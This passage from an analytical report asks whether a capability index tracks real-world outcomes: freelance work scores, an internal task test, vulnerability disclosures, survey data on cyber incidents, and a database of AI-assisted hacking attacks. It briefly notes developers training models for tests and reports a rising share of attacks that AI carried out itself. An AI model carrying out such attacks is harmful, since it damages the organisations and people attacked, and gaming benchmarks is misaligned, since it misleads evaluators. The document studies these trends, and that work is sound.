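The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached about 21%. The three models rank in the same order on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were then tied for first.

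The gap between 21% and 41.3% is about 1 logit, or 0.2 logits per ECI point, which is close to the slope of ARC-AGI. A five-point difference in ECI at the top of the scale therefore accompanied a large difference in paid work. But three models at two levels of ability are too few to show that the ECI predicts this better than percent correct on a good benchmark would, and the strongest model is also the newest.

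A second set of work results matches the index less closely. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. In Lee's figures, however, GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch AI's general index by 166 to 164, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on its software engineering index by 167 to 164.

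Eleven tasks are too few to tell which index was right. If the difference between two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 7.5 points, far larger than the difference we would expect from a gap of two or three ECI points. The test is more informative about the models' absolute level of performance. Hong found that even the models that top the ECI don't meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees, though a score of 65% sounds high.

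Hong and colleagues give three reasons why performance on benchmarks differs from performance at work. Benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier AI rather than performance relative to people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Converting percent correct to θ removes none of these problems, because θ is estimated from the same answers.

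### Reported vulnerabilities and attacks

Real-world security data are even harder to connect with a capability score. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious software vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. But organisations using the model were also spending much more on finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI adds that, according to the security startup AISLE, even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Disclosures also come mostly from defenders' work, so a rise may mean less harm later.

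Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in reported incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. At the recent pace, the best ECI score rises by about 3.5 points in three months. The polls don't show that a gain of that size is harmless, because they can miss a moderate change in incidents. If 10% of adults reported an incident and each poll had 1,000 respondents, a rise to 12% would be within the margin of error. The polls might also miss attacks on companies.

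Attackers may also use weaker models than those at the top of the index. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An analyst who matches this month's incidents with this month's highest θ may therefore be measuring the ability of a model the attackers didn't use.

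*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks in which attackers used AI or credibly may have done so. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. These counts would correlate strongly with θ, but the calendar year alone accounts for 97% of the variation in their logarithm, so almost any measure that rose over those four years would seem to predict them. The counts also include only published reports, so they depend partly on how closely people were looking for such attacks.

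A more useful outcome is how much of an attack the AI carried out itself. In the database, the AI carried out the attack itself in none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 (45%). If θ measures something relevant to harm, this should happen more often in attacks that used more able models, even within a single year. Testing this requires knowing which model each attacker used, but the reports name the model in only 119 of the 289 cases.
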